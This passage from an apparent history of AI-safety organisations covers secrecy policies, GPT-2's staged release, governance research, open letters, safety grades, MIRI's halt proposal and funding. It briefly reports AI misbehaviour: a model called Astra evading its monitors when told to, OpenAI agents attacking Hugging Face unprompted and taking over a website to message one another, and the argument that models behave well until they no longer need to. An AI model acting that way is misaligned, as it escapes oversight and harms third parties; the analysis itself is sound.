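Readers were divided. Ben Pace, commenting on Bensinger's post, called the policy "a very bad strategy" for building a field, but thought it made sense for an institute concerned only with research progress. Donald Hobson worried about bright young people who might join MIRI in five years and would want to read its work first. TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on related subjects, did not want to spend it rediscovering what MIRI already knew. John Maxwell argued that several independent teams are less likely to overlook the same fatal flaw.

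Maxwell's objection looks strongest in hindsight. When MIRI reported in 2020 that its main undisclosed programme had largely failed, Soares did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Outsiders could not help him find out, and they can't learn much from the failure. He also said the work had moved too slowly, although secrecy was supposed to speed it up. The work might have gone even more slowly in public, and MIRI did not blame the policy and continued to keep most of its research private by default.

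The danger MIRI feared, that its ideas would hasten AGI, has also become less likely. Soares conceded in 2018 that MIRI's ideas would probably have little effect on how soon AGI arrived if deep learning was already close to producing it, and deep learning has advanced enormously since then without those ideas.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI faced a similar decision in February 2019, three months after MIRI's announcement, when it presented GPT-2, a language model that had learned to predict the next word from about eight million web pages. GPT-2 could add several plausible paragraphs to almost any opening, including the start of a news report about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI published a paper and released a small version of the model, but withheld the full version, the training data and the training code. It worried that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news,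 impersonate others and produce spam.

OpenAI then released the model in stages. The first version had 124 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, came out in November. Between releases, OpenAI and its partners looked for misuse and studied how well people and programs could detect text generated by the model.

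Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get publicity. Academics also complained that they could not test claims about a model they could not run. In August two recent graduates of Brown University released their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. The unilateralist's curse applied here too, since any competent team with enough money could release such a model even if OpenAI withheld its own.

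When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Readers in one survey rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the previous version's (6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72). OpenAI also reported that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. It hoped the episode would be a useful test case for developers of more powerful models.

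GPT-2 now looks harmless, so the critics were probably right about the model. OpenAI's caution was still reasonable, because the delay did little harm and OpenAI could learn something at each stage before doing anything irreversible. But safe experience with a small model is only weak evidence that a much larger one would be safe, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

OpenAI described its method but withheld the model it had built, which protected the public for only a few months. Critics could still argue about an actual paper and model. MIRI withheld its ideas, which could stay secret much longer, and its critics had to guess what they were.

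### The university centres

FHI, CSER, CFI and CHAI had much less freedom to keep their research private. Academics need publications to get jobs and grants, and doctoral students have to write theses that examiners can read. Some funders also have rules about publication. The European Research Council, which helped pay for Bostrom's openness paper, requires researchers to make papers from its grants free to read.

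The centres also had less to hide, because none of them trained the most powerful models. Their researchers could still leave a dangerous detail out of a paper, but they could not build a career on undisclosed results. Publishing let outsiders check their work. Carey, for example, could test the off-switch result because Berkeley's researchers had published their mathematics, whereas nobody outside MIRI could test the work in its 2017 programme.

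### What OpenAI shares in 2026

OpenAI never released the weights (the learned parameters) of GPT-3, and in 2020 it began selling access to the model instead. In 2023 it published a technical report on GPT-4 that omitted the model's size, its training data and the computing power used. OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons. Outsiders can't tell how much of the secrecy each reason accounts for, and a company has an incentive to emphasise safety. The same year, Sutskever said OpenAI had been wrong to share so much.

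Altman was less certain, and in January 2025 he wrote that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. That August it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Anyone can download their weights, and the smaller model runs on a good laptop. The models do not count as open source under the strictest definitions, which also require detailed information about the training data.

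Anyone who has a model's weights can train its safeguards away, and OpenAI can't repair the copies. Before the release, OpenAI therefore tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible by training it further in biology and hacking. It concluded that even this version did not reach its threshold for high risk. This is a better test than waiting for misuse, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, because it happens before a release that can't be undone.

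| Kind of openness | OpenAI's position in 2015 | OpenAI's practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Strongly encourages researchers to publish | Publishes safety findings and some research, but not full details of its leading models |
| Code and models | Encourages researchers to publish code; does not mention trained models | Offers some open-weight models, but keeps the weights of GPT-6 Astra |
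| Benefits | Aims to build value for everyone | Offers a free version of ChatGPT and sells more capable services |
| Outside scrutiny | Makes no promise | Has agreements with four outside organisations |

OpenAI's researchers also have a blog for alignment work that is too early or too narrow for a paper. OpenAI's *Hello World* calls the blog "a lab notebook" and says the researchers want feedback on work they would otherwise not have published. MIRI had treated this kind of unfinished research as the least useful to share.

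OpenAI publishes safety work but withholds the weights of its best models, which is close to what Bostrom recommended. It has published unflattering results, such as Astra's ability to evade monitoring. But readers see only what OpenAI chooses to publish, and they can't repeat most of the tests without access to the model.

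## Policy work: research, advice and public campaigns

OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 model for nine months, but it could not stop two graduates from releasing a replica. Only governments can make rules that bind every developer, and people at all seven organisations have tried to influence government policy.

These organisations have worked on policy in four ways. FHI's researchers founded a field of study, because officials can't act well on questions nobody has examined. CSER's founders and Stuart Russell have advised officials, who have to make decisions whether or not the research is finished. FLI and, more recently, MIRI campaign in public, because politicians rarely pass costly laws that no voter has asked for. OpenAI lobbies as a company on rules that would bind it. It knows things about its models that outsiders don't, but it has the most to gain from a lenient law.

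### FHI and the study of AI governance

In 2017 FHI started a Governance of AI Program under Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who also worked at Yale. Sandberg writes that the programme and its research agenda gave the field "a name, a plan, and a home".

In *AI Governance* (2018), Dafoe asked whether the people who build and use AI will have the incentives, time and training to do so for everyone's benefit. He imagined a leading laboratory seeing, a year later, that a major effort would probably give it superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months, perhaps in persuasion, hacking or AI research itself. The laboratory wouldn't know which abilities would come first or how hard it would be to make them safe. Dafoe wanted scholars to have advice ready for the laboratory, governments and the public before such a situation arose.

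He compared the work to planning a new city. City planning requires finding out how strong steel is and what it costs, just as this work requires studying what AI can do and how fast it is improving. It also requires understanding what developers, residents and businesses want and how their rivalry could leave them all worse off, and drawing up a plan for a city worth living in.

Dafoe listed four possible catastrophes. Surveillance and autonomous weapons could make a tyranny almost impossible to overthrow. AI could lead a great power to start a preventive war, or make a crisis move too fast for people to control. Developers could build superhuman systems with the wrong goals. Even if humanity avoided these, competition might gradually destroy what people value. For example, a company that treats its staff well may have to copy a harsher rival or go bankrupt, and countries could repeatedly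 face the same kind of choice.

In each case much of the harm would fall on people who had no part in the decision, including people in other countries and later generations. Markets deal badly with such harms, which is why Dafoe emphasised institutions so heavily. He thought the right ones could greatly reduce the risks and might even eliminate them. That is optimistic in the case of superhuman systems with the wrong goals, because an institution can't make a machine safe if nobody knows how, though it could stop people from building the machine until somebody does.

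Dafoe deliberately did not say which questions mattered most. That was sensible in a document meant to attract researchers with different skills, but a busy official would have learned little from it about what to do. The group was also small. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he said "almost a dozen" people were working on the problem. In *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, Dafoe thanked the group's funders, including Open Philanthropy, the Leverhulme Trust and FLI, so the new field relied on the same few donors as the older organisations.

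Its researchers soon produced more specific work. Jeffrey Ding's 2018 report on China's AI industry corrected several common beliefs about how it compared with America's. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", in which a company promises to give away part of its profits if they ever exceed a very high threshold, such as 1 per cent of the world's economic output. Such a promise costs little today because hardly anyone expects to have to keep it, but a company that did become that rich would have a strong motive to escape it.

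In 2021 the programme left Oxford and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

### The Malicious Use report

FHI's best-known policy report began with a workshop in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of CSER chaired it, and CFI helped organise it. Experts on AI, robotics and computer security gave talks on the first day. Groups then discussed how people might misuse AI and how to prevent it. A smaller group met the next day and voted on which measures seemed useful and practical. Brundage, Avin and others wrote a draft and sent it to all the attendees and to other specialists.

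A year later, 26 authors from OpenAI, Oxford, Cambridge, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group) and elsewhere published the result. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) considered only deliberate harm, and only technology that existed or might plausibly exist within five years.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted that AI would make existing attacks cheaper, make new ones possible, and make attacks more precise and harder to trace. Its clearest example is spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a message designed to fool one particular person. Before AI, criminals had to choose between reaching many people and deceiving them well. Someone who researches each victim might send 20 convincing emails a day and fool two people, while a program that could do the same research might send 20,000 and fool 2,000.

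Brundage and colleagues gave similar examples for physical and political security. A few people might control a swarm of thousands of tiny drones, and a government might use AI to analyse everything its surveillance collects. They did not claim to know whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the long run.

They made four recommendations:

1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers.
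2. Researchers should take seriously the possibility that others will misuse their work, and should warn the people concerned when they can foresee harm.
3. AI developers should borrow good practices from fields that have dealt with misuse for longer, such as computer security.
4. A wider range of people should join the discussion.

It is hard to disagree with any of these recommendations, or to show that anybody has failed to follow them. The appendix on further research is more useful. It suggests, for example, letting people use a powerful system over the internet without giving them the code, so that the owner can limit how fast they use it and enforce rules against misuse. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 this way in 2020, when Brundage and his co-author Jack Clark both worked there. The arrangement also made commercial sense, so it's difficult to know how much the report influenced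 the company. Some people at the workshop thought concentrated power was the greatest danger, and power could become more concentrated if a few companies controlled everyone's access to AI.

The report's focus on deliberate harm also excluded incidents like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents did what a criminal gang might have done, although nobody had told them to. The incident was both an accident and an attack, which researchers had usually treated as separate subjects.

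### Advising officials

Advisers do much of their work in private, so outsiders seldom learn what they achieved. One of the easier cases to trace involves Martin Rees, CSER's co-founder, who sits in the House of Lords. In 2021 he served on a Lords committee that examined how the British government prepares for extreme risks. The committee criticised the government's main assessment for looking only two years ahead. A disaster with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year has only a 2 per cent chance of happening in two years, but a 63 per cent chance in a century.

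By 2023 the government was assessing accidents and natural hazards over five years instead of two. CSER's founders wanted this kind of change, although five years is still very short for anyone worried about the rest of the century. The Royal Academy of Engineering had also reviewed the government's methods, so the change can't be credited to Rees's committee alone.

Russell's advice is easier to judge because he gave much of it in public. In July 2023 he testified to a US Senate subcommittee alongside Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei. He called for a right to know whether one is dealing with a machine and a ban on programs that can decide to kill people. He also asked for a compulsory off switch, to be used if a system copied itself or broke into other computers, and for a rule that companies withdraw systems that broke the rules.

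Russell thought it was no excuse for developers to say that nobody knows how to guarantee that a language model will obey such rules. We don't let an airline sell tickets while its engineers are still working out how to keep the aircraft in the air. But his rules might keep every large language model off the market, including the many that do far more good than harm, so legislators would have to decide how much proof to demand. His rule against breaking into computers looks wiser now than in 2023.

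Russell also helped to convene meetings between Western and Chinese experts, along with Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The agreement doesn't bind any government, but it gives officials on each side some evidence that scientists on the other share their fears.

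### FLI's open letters

FLI's first big campaign was against weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. In July 2015 it published an open letter in which AI researchers asked for a ban. Two years later, FLI and Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which tiny drones use face recognition to murder students. Paul Scharre, a military analyst who co-wrote the Malicious Use report, accused the film's makers of scaremongering, arguing that governments could develop defences against small drones. Russell and his allies disputed this. Ten years after the letter, states had not agreed on a treaty.

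FLI published a far more famous letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. FLI asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and it wanted governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. Developers would use the time to agree on safety rules, and outside experts would check that they followed them. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk.

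No leading company announced a pause, and Musk had founded xAI that same month. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short, and he wrote in *Time* that governments should stop all large training runs indefinitely. Max Tegmark said later that year that executives had told him they wanted to slow down but could not do it alone. If they were sincere, it was more useful to ask governments to stop all the companies than to ask the companies to stop themselves.

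The letter did help to make the subject respectable. Within eight months the US Senate had held hearings on AI, and the British government had hosted an international summit on AI safety. ChatGPT probably did more, since millions of people had by then seen for themselves what a language model could do.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, who had written a well-known critique of large language models, accused FLI of spreading hype about "powerful digital minds" in the letter and distracting people from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking data without permission. They wanted laws to make companies more open about their systems and accountable for the results.

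They were partly right about hype, because warnings that a product may one day threaten humanity make it sound impressive, and some investors may like that. But a demand to stop developing the product would be unlikely to help promote it.

The claim about distraction is weaker. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People who had read about existential risks from AI became more worried about them, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and false information. The experiments don't show how politicians divide their time, but anyone who claims that worrying about one kind of harm reduces worry about the other should now provide evidence.

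In October 2025 FLI organised a much stronger statement, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that this could be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio signed it, along with Prince Harry, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former adviser Susan Rice. Stix and Maas had recommended this kind of agreement, in which people support the same measure without sharing their reasons.

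Requiring scientific consensus could make the prohibition permanent, because scientists may not be able to agree that superintelligence is safe until somebody has built something very close to it. A regulator would also have to decide before a training run began whether it could produce a superintelligence. FLI can fairly reply that drug companies have to satisfy regulators before they sell a drug, and that nobody should build superintelligence if nobody can show it is safe. The comparison is imperfect, however, because drug companies can begin with small trials on volunteers.

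FLI has changed its language as well as its demands. In 2015 it was asking researchers to make AI beneficial. By December 2026 its home page carried the slogan "Fighting for a human future" and listed a "Pro-Human AI Declaration".

### Grading the companies

FLI also tries to embarrass AI companies into behaving better. Since 2024 it has asked outside experts to grade them on safety, and its staff hope that easily compared grades will press them to improve. The most recent grades are in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July.

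| Company | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 | Existential safety, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
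| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

Seven reviewers, including Russell, judged the companies on 37 indicators in six areas. FLI gave the reviewers public documents and the companies' survey answers, with a cutoff of 3 June 2026 for evidence. Each reviewer graded each area, and FLI averaged the grades. It publishes the evidence but keeps each reviewer's grades confidential.

The letter grades exaggerate some differences. On the American scale FLI uses, a C+ begins at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02. The low grades may also partly reflect missing survey responses. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* names Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral as the companies that didn't respond, and they finished in the bottom four places. A company that refuses to describe its precautions may have none, but the reviewers can't be sure. Mistral, which releases models for anyone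 to download, objected that FLI's framework did not suit its approach.

Companies might also suspect bias, since FLI wants to ban what several of them are trying to build. But the grades for existential safety are so low that a more sympathetic panel would probably have reached the same main result. When Fortune (2025) covered the previous edition, Tegmark said the reviewers had found it "jarring" that companies were pursuing superintelligence without a plan for managing it safely.

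There is little sign that bad grades have changed this. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their systems became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes Tegmark's conclusion that "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff". The index may be more useful to legislators, because some of its recommendations are specific enough to put into law, such as barring OpenAI's leaders from overruling the company's safety advisory group.

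### MIRI's campaign for a halt

By 2023 MIRI's leaders had abandoned their main research programme as largely a failure, and they did not expect other researchers to solve the alignment problem in time. They also saw that ChatGPT and FLI's letter had made officials and journalists more willing to listen. In January 2024 Malo Bourgon announced that MIRI would put policy first, public communication second and research third. Its main aim was now an international agreement to stop progress towards AI that is smarter than humans.

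The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) argues in four steps that if researchers build a superintelligence with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". The first step is that AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level. Go programs, for instance, went from never having beaten a professional to beating the best players in the world within a year. The other steps are that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals, that those goals would very probably be the wrong ones, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.

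Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made this case to a wider public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). One of their arguments for the third step is an analogy with evolution. Humans evolved a taste for sweet food because it provided energy, then invented sweeteners that provide almost none. Similarly, a developer might train a machine to be helpful and get one with a different goal that happened to produce helpful behaviour during training.

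This shows that training can produce the wrong goal, but not that it nearly always will. Nobody supervised evolution, whereas developers can test a model, find some of its faults and retrain it. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a clever enough model will behave well until it no longer needs to. OpenAI found that Astra could evade its monitors when told to, which makes this answer harder to dismiss.

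Someone can support MIRI's policy without sharing its confidence. Suppose a reader gives each of the four steps an 80 per cent chance of being right if the earlier ones are. The chance that building a superintelligence kills everyone is then about 41 per cent. This is much lower than MIRI's estimate, but still far more risk than people accept when they board an aircraft.

Soares was still pessimistic in late 2026. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he thinks humanity probably has less than ten years left and has stopped saving for retirement. He does not think the outcome is inevitable. The attack on Hugging Face gave him some hope because it demonstrated part of his argument to the public without, as far as anyone knows, doing lasting harm.

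### How a halt might work

In November 2025 MIRI's technical governance team published a draft of the international agreement it wants. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run using more than 10²⁴ calculations, roughly a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate GPT-4 needed. Runs using between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would be legal under supervision. Anyone who owned a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to register it and keep it where inspectors could monitor it. People could keep using the AI systems they already had.

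The limit on chips makes the limit on training easier to enforce. An H100 can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training, so 16 of them would need about five years to do 10²⁴ calculations. A data centre with 100,000 would need about seven hours. Inspectors could therefore ignore most small computers and concentrate on large clusters, which are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could also count new ones as they left the production line. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would help find chips that the inspectors had missed.

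The plan's greatest technical weakness is that researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer calculations. If the number needed halved every year, after ten years a training run of 10²⁴ calculations would achieve what takes about 10²⁷ now. The draft therefore also bans some AI research. Governments would find this ban much harder to verify, because a scientist can work on an algorithm on paper. They would have to monitor researchers as well as machines, which is uncomfortably close to the surveillance that Cremer and Kemp feared.

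Enforcement would be even harder. Soares thinks countries should treat a rogue superintelligence at least as seriously as nuclear weapons, and he compares stopping one to American attacks on Iran's uranium plants. He told an interviewer, "I can imagine being in favor of air strikes on Canadian data centers" if Canada had a real chance of building a superintelligence. Unlike Canada, China has nuclear weapons, and an attack on its data centres could start the great-power war that was second on Dafoe's list of catastrophes.

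The agreement could therefore work only if both the United States and China wanted it. Neither had shown much sign of wanting it when MIRI published the draft, and MIRI's team admitted that the political will did not exist. The draft could still be useful, because governments would need a plan quickly if a worse accident than the one at Hugging Face changed their minds, and it's better to argue about the details now. When asked what he would fund with unlimited money, Soares said he would buy the whole AI chip supply chain and refuse to sell any chips.

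### What OpenAI has asked of governments

OpenAI has changed its position on regulation twice since it released ChatGPT. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license the most capable models and take away the licences of companies that broke its safety rules. He, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever also proposed an international inspectorate for superintelligence, like the one for nuclear energy. But OpenAI was also lobbying European officials to make their AI law less demanding for general-purpose models like its own, *Time* reported that June.

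By 2025 OpenAI was asking for much less regulation. In March it proposed that the federal government protect AI companies from state laws in return for their voluntary cooperation. In May Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before companies released powerful models would be "disastrous". Brockman became a major donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state laws on AI.

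OpenAI reversed itself again on 9 September 2026 by calling for mandatory national AI safety rules. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* quotes OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, as saying that AI which speeds up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". OpenAI wanted Congress to act before it adjourned in December and require common tests, independent assessments, better security and reports of serious incidents. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that OpenAI wanted models evaluated before release.

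OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, including two on independent audits that the governor signed that day. It said it had "not endorsed" some of the bills earlier, but NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that it had lobbied against some of them.

OpenAI cited a recent jump in what AI could do. This is believable, because its own agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier. But the company also had other reasons to seem responsible, since it was preparing to go public and reporters kept finding incidents it had not disclosed. In the spring, its agents had taken over a German website and used it to leave messages for one another, and company officials had known for weeks without telling the public. Whatever OpenAI's motives for asking Congress to make companies report incidents, its failure to report one of its own is a good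 argument for the law.

Critics close to the White House say the big AI companies want rules that would protect them from competition. Audit requirements could have that effect, since a $5 million audit would cost a company with $50 billion in revenue 0.01% of that revenue, but would cost one with $20 million a quarter of it. OpenAI replied that the rules should cover only the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, and should not restrict models that anyone can download. This would protect most small companies, although a growing one might still avoid building a model powerful enough to need an audit.

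A proposal that benefits a company can still be right. Legislators have to ask who would write the tests, who would pay the auditors, and whether anyone could stop a release if the results were bad. An auditor that depends on OpenAI for most of its income may be reluctant to fail OpenAI's models. The company's staff know its models best, so officials should listen to them about what the tests need to measure, but let someone else decide what counts as passing.

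*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills that members of Congress had proposed by December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to organise tests of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. OpenAI had sought protection from state laws in 2025, but none of the bills would override stronger state laws.

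Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Altman asked for a very similar requirement in 2023 and called it disastrous two years later. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. OpenAI backed it in September, before Trahan revised it, because it would require independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

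## Institutional form, money and independence

The seven organisations have faced pressure from the funders, hosts and investors they depend on. To be independent, an organisation must be able to choose what it studies, hire and spend as it thinks best, and refuse a funder or an owner and survive.

An organisation can have one of these freedoms without the others. A professor with a permanent job can study almost anything but may wait months for permission to hire an assistant. A charity can hire quickly but may have to dismiss staff if its main donor loses interest. A company can afford far more staff, but its investors will expect a return.

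| Organisation | Form | Main funders, with some of the largest sums | Who can overrule its leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | Oxford institute, 2005–24 | Oxford Martin School, £2.5m up to 2014; Open Philanthropy, £14.9m in 2017–18 | The Faculty of Philosophy and the university |
| CSER | Cambridge centre | Jaan Tallinn, who paid its first costs; Templeton World Charity Foundation | The university |
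| CFI | Cambridge centre | Leverhulme Trust, £10m over ten years | The university |
| CHAI | Berkeley centre | Open Philanthropy, about $17m in 2016 and 2021 | The university |
| MIRI | US charity | An anonymous cryptocurrency donor, $15.6m in 2021; Open Philanthropy, $6.2m in 2020 | Its own board |
| FLI | US charity | Vitalik Buterin, about $665m in 2021; Elon Musk, $10m in 2015 | Its own board |
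| OpenAI | Nonprofit that controls a company | Donors, about $130m; Microsoft, $1bn in 2019 and much more later | The nonprofit's board, and in practice staff and investors |

### FHI's money and Oxford's rules

FHI's funding for its first eleven years totalled a little over £4 million, less than £400,000 a year. Sandberg reports that 60 per cent came from the Oxford Martin School, created with a gift from James Martin, 20 per cent from the insurer Amlin, and 20 per cent from private donors. Amlin's £0.9 million paid for work on insurance models, which Sandberg describes as useful but not a natural fit for the institute.

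The success of *Superintelligence* made FHI much richer. The European Research Council awarded it €2 million, and Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant came from what was then the largest donation in the Faculty of Philosophy's history. FHI's researchers could now choose their own subjects and set up their own teams, and the staff grew to about 40.

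But FHI could not spend a large part of the £13.3 million. The faculty had little capacity to process appointments, and in 2020 it stopped FHI from hiring or raising funds. FHI's administrators once counted 308 emails that they had to read or write before they could use a small grant that both the funder and the university had already approved.

These delays affected urgent research. During the first wave of Covid-19, Jan Kulveit of FHI led a project to forecast the disease's spread. He wanted to extend it to the whole world and warn governments about a possible second wave, and a philanthropic funder offered to pay. According to Ough, the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

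The governance programme, by then FHI's largest team, left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. Other researchers left when their contracts ended or their prospects looked poor, and by June 2022 FHI had no more staff than in 2017. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, learned of the closure in March 2024 when an IT worker told him he would have to return his computer. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

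### Why Oxford closed it

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Oxford told Ough that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close FHI after doing so, and that it recognised the institute's "important contribution". It told Bostrom that it did not have the capacity to manage FHI. Oxford has said much less than FHI, and the head of the faculty declined to comment, so most of the evidence comes from FHI's side.

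Sandberg admits that he and his FHI colleagues did not invest enough in university politics, misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take their messages, and partly failed to replace their informal structure as the institute grew. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped run FHI before moving to CSER, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Its minor offences included using Gmail instead of the university's email system, travelling without filling in risk assessments, and forgetting to cancel a guest's SIM card, which the faculty had to keep paying for.

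Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership, but thought Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Someone passed the letter to the faculty, and Bostrom thought this set FHI back by about a year. FHI had asked Open Philanthropy to make the case to Oxford's vice-chancellor for giving FHI more autonomy. FHI staff told Ough that the university did not take this well.

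In January 2023 Bostrom published a racist email he had sent to the Extropians list in 1996, along with an apology, because he had learned that somebody else was about to release it. In it he had claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Oxford suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. Bostrom says the university later told him that the email had nothing to do with FHI's closure. Even so, his suspension left FHI without its director for months while its survival was in doubt.

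The faculty was entitled to expect FHI to follow its rules, but forgotten paperwork is a poor reason to stop a well-funded institute from hiring for years. The deeper mismatch was that FHI had become larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its staff were not philosophers. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, said the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". The Global Priorities Institute, which had similar interests but did more conventional academic work, was still open under the same faculty when FHI closed. This suggests the faculty could tolerate unusual questions if the people asking them behaved like ordinary academics.

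FHI's leaders considered moving to the Faculty of Physics, joining an Oxford college, or leaving the university. Bostrom now wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020. The governance programme's success after it left suggests he is right, but his staff did not want to lose their connection with Oxford. The university's name had probably helped them persuade parliaments and the United Nations to listen when few people took their subject seriously.

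### Cambridge and Berkeley

CSER and CFI have had less upheaval. In 2023 Cambridge put them and a third centre, on human-inspired AI, into its Institute for Technology and Humanity, led by CFI's Stephen Cave. They still have to follow university rules on hiring and spending, but they fit into Cambridge better than FHI fitted into Oxford. CFI's staff, for example, teach master's students, who bring in fees and give Cambridge a reason to keep the centre when a grant ends. At FHI, Bostrom had protected his researchers from teaching so that they could think, which was good for their work but meant that fewer people at Oxford would miss them.

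CHAI is protected differently, because Stuart Russell and his Berkeley partners are established professors whose jobs don't depend on the centre. Russell could sign FLI's 2023 call for a pause without a donor's approval. Most FHI researchers had two- or three-year contracts, and Sandberg estimates that FHI offered extensions to only about 30 per cent of them. He defends these contracts because they let FHI take a chance on unusual people, but they also made it easy for Oxford to close the institute by waiting for them to expire.

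A professor's post does not pay for her research staff. Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant to CHAI was for five years, and the Leverhulme Trust's grant to CFI was for ten years from its award in 2015. Unless the funders extended them, both centres now have to replace the largest grants they have had. They may have to change what they study to get new funding, because a professor can usually keep her subject when a grant ends, but her research assistants have to take whatever work is funded.

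### Charities and cryptocurrency

MIRI was a charity outside any university, so it could hire Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has no degree. Sandberg complains that Oxford made it nearly impossible to employ people without conventional academic backgrounds. But MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had very little money in its early years. Brian and Sabine Atkins paid many of the first bills. In 2006 Peter Thiel offered $100,000 to match other people's gifts, and his foundation eventually gave more than $1 million. Much of the rest came from small donors who already agreed with the institute. In 2009 its budget was only about $540,000.

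Some of MIRI's supporters then became rich from cryptocurrency. In 2021 an anonymous donor gave it $15.6 million, the largest gift it had ever received, and Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave $4.4 million. The anonymous donor limited how much MIRI could spend each year until 2025. Such a limit gives an organisation less freedom, but it also keeps it from overspending out of enthusiasm and gives it time to find other donors.

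MIRI used its independence to continue its mathematical research after Open Philanthropy's reviewers reported in 2016 that they were unimpressed, and to stop publishing most of its results two years later. Open Philanthropy still gave it larger grants. But nobody outside MIRI had the authority to make it correct its mistakes. Donors could refuse to give more, as Karnofsky had recommended in 2012, but that is a crude way to improve an organisation. Staff at an independent organisation also have less protection. When MIRI ended its agent foundations team in 2024, the researchers had no university department to return to.

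FLI became far richer than MIRI through a donation of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency with a dog as its mascot. Its creators had sent Buterin an enormous quantity of the coins without asking him, partly for publicity. In 2021 he gave away a large share of them, and FLI turned its part into about $665 million, almost a hundred times the value of its 2015 grant programme. Spending 4 per cent a year from an endowment of that size provides about $27 million annually, and the endowment may last indefinitely.

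FLI used the gift to launch a $25 million grant programme, fund fellowships for doctoral students and recent graduates, and expand its policy work. The gift also gave FLI more freedom to criticise others. In July 2026 its reviewers gave an F to xAI, whose founder, Elon Musk, had given $10 million for FLI's first grants. FLI might have found that grade harder to publish if it had needed more money from him.

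FLI's endowment lets it refuse a funder more easily than any other organisation in the group, but also makes it harder for anyone to correct FLI if it is wrong. Small donors can put pressure on a charity that depends on them by leaving, whereas FLI could lose all its other supporters and continue for decades under a small board that includes several of its founders.

### OpenAI's donors and investors

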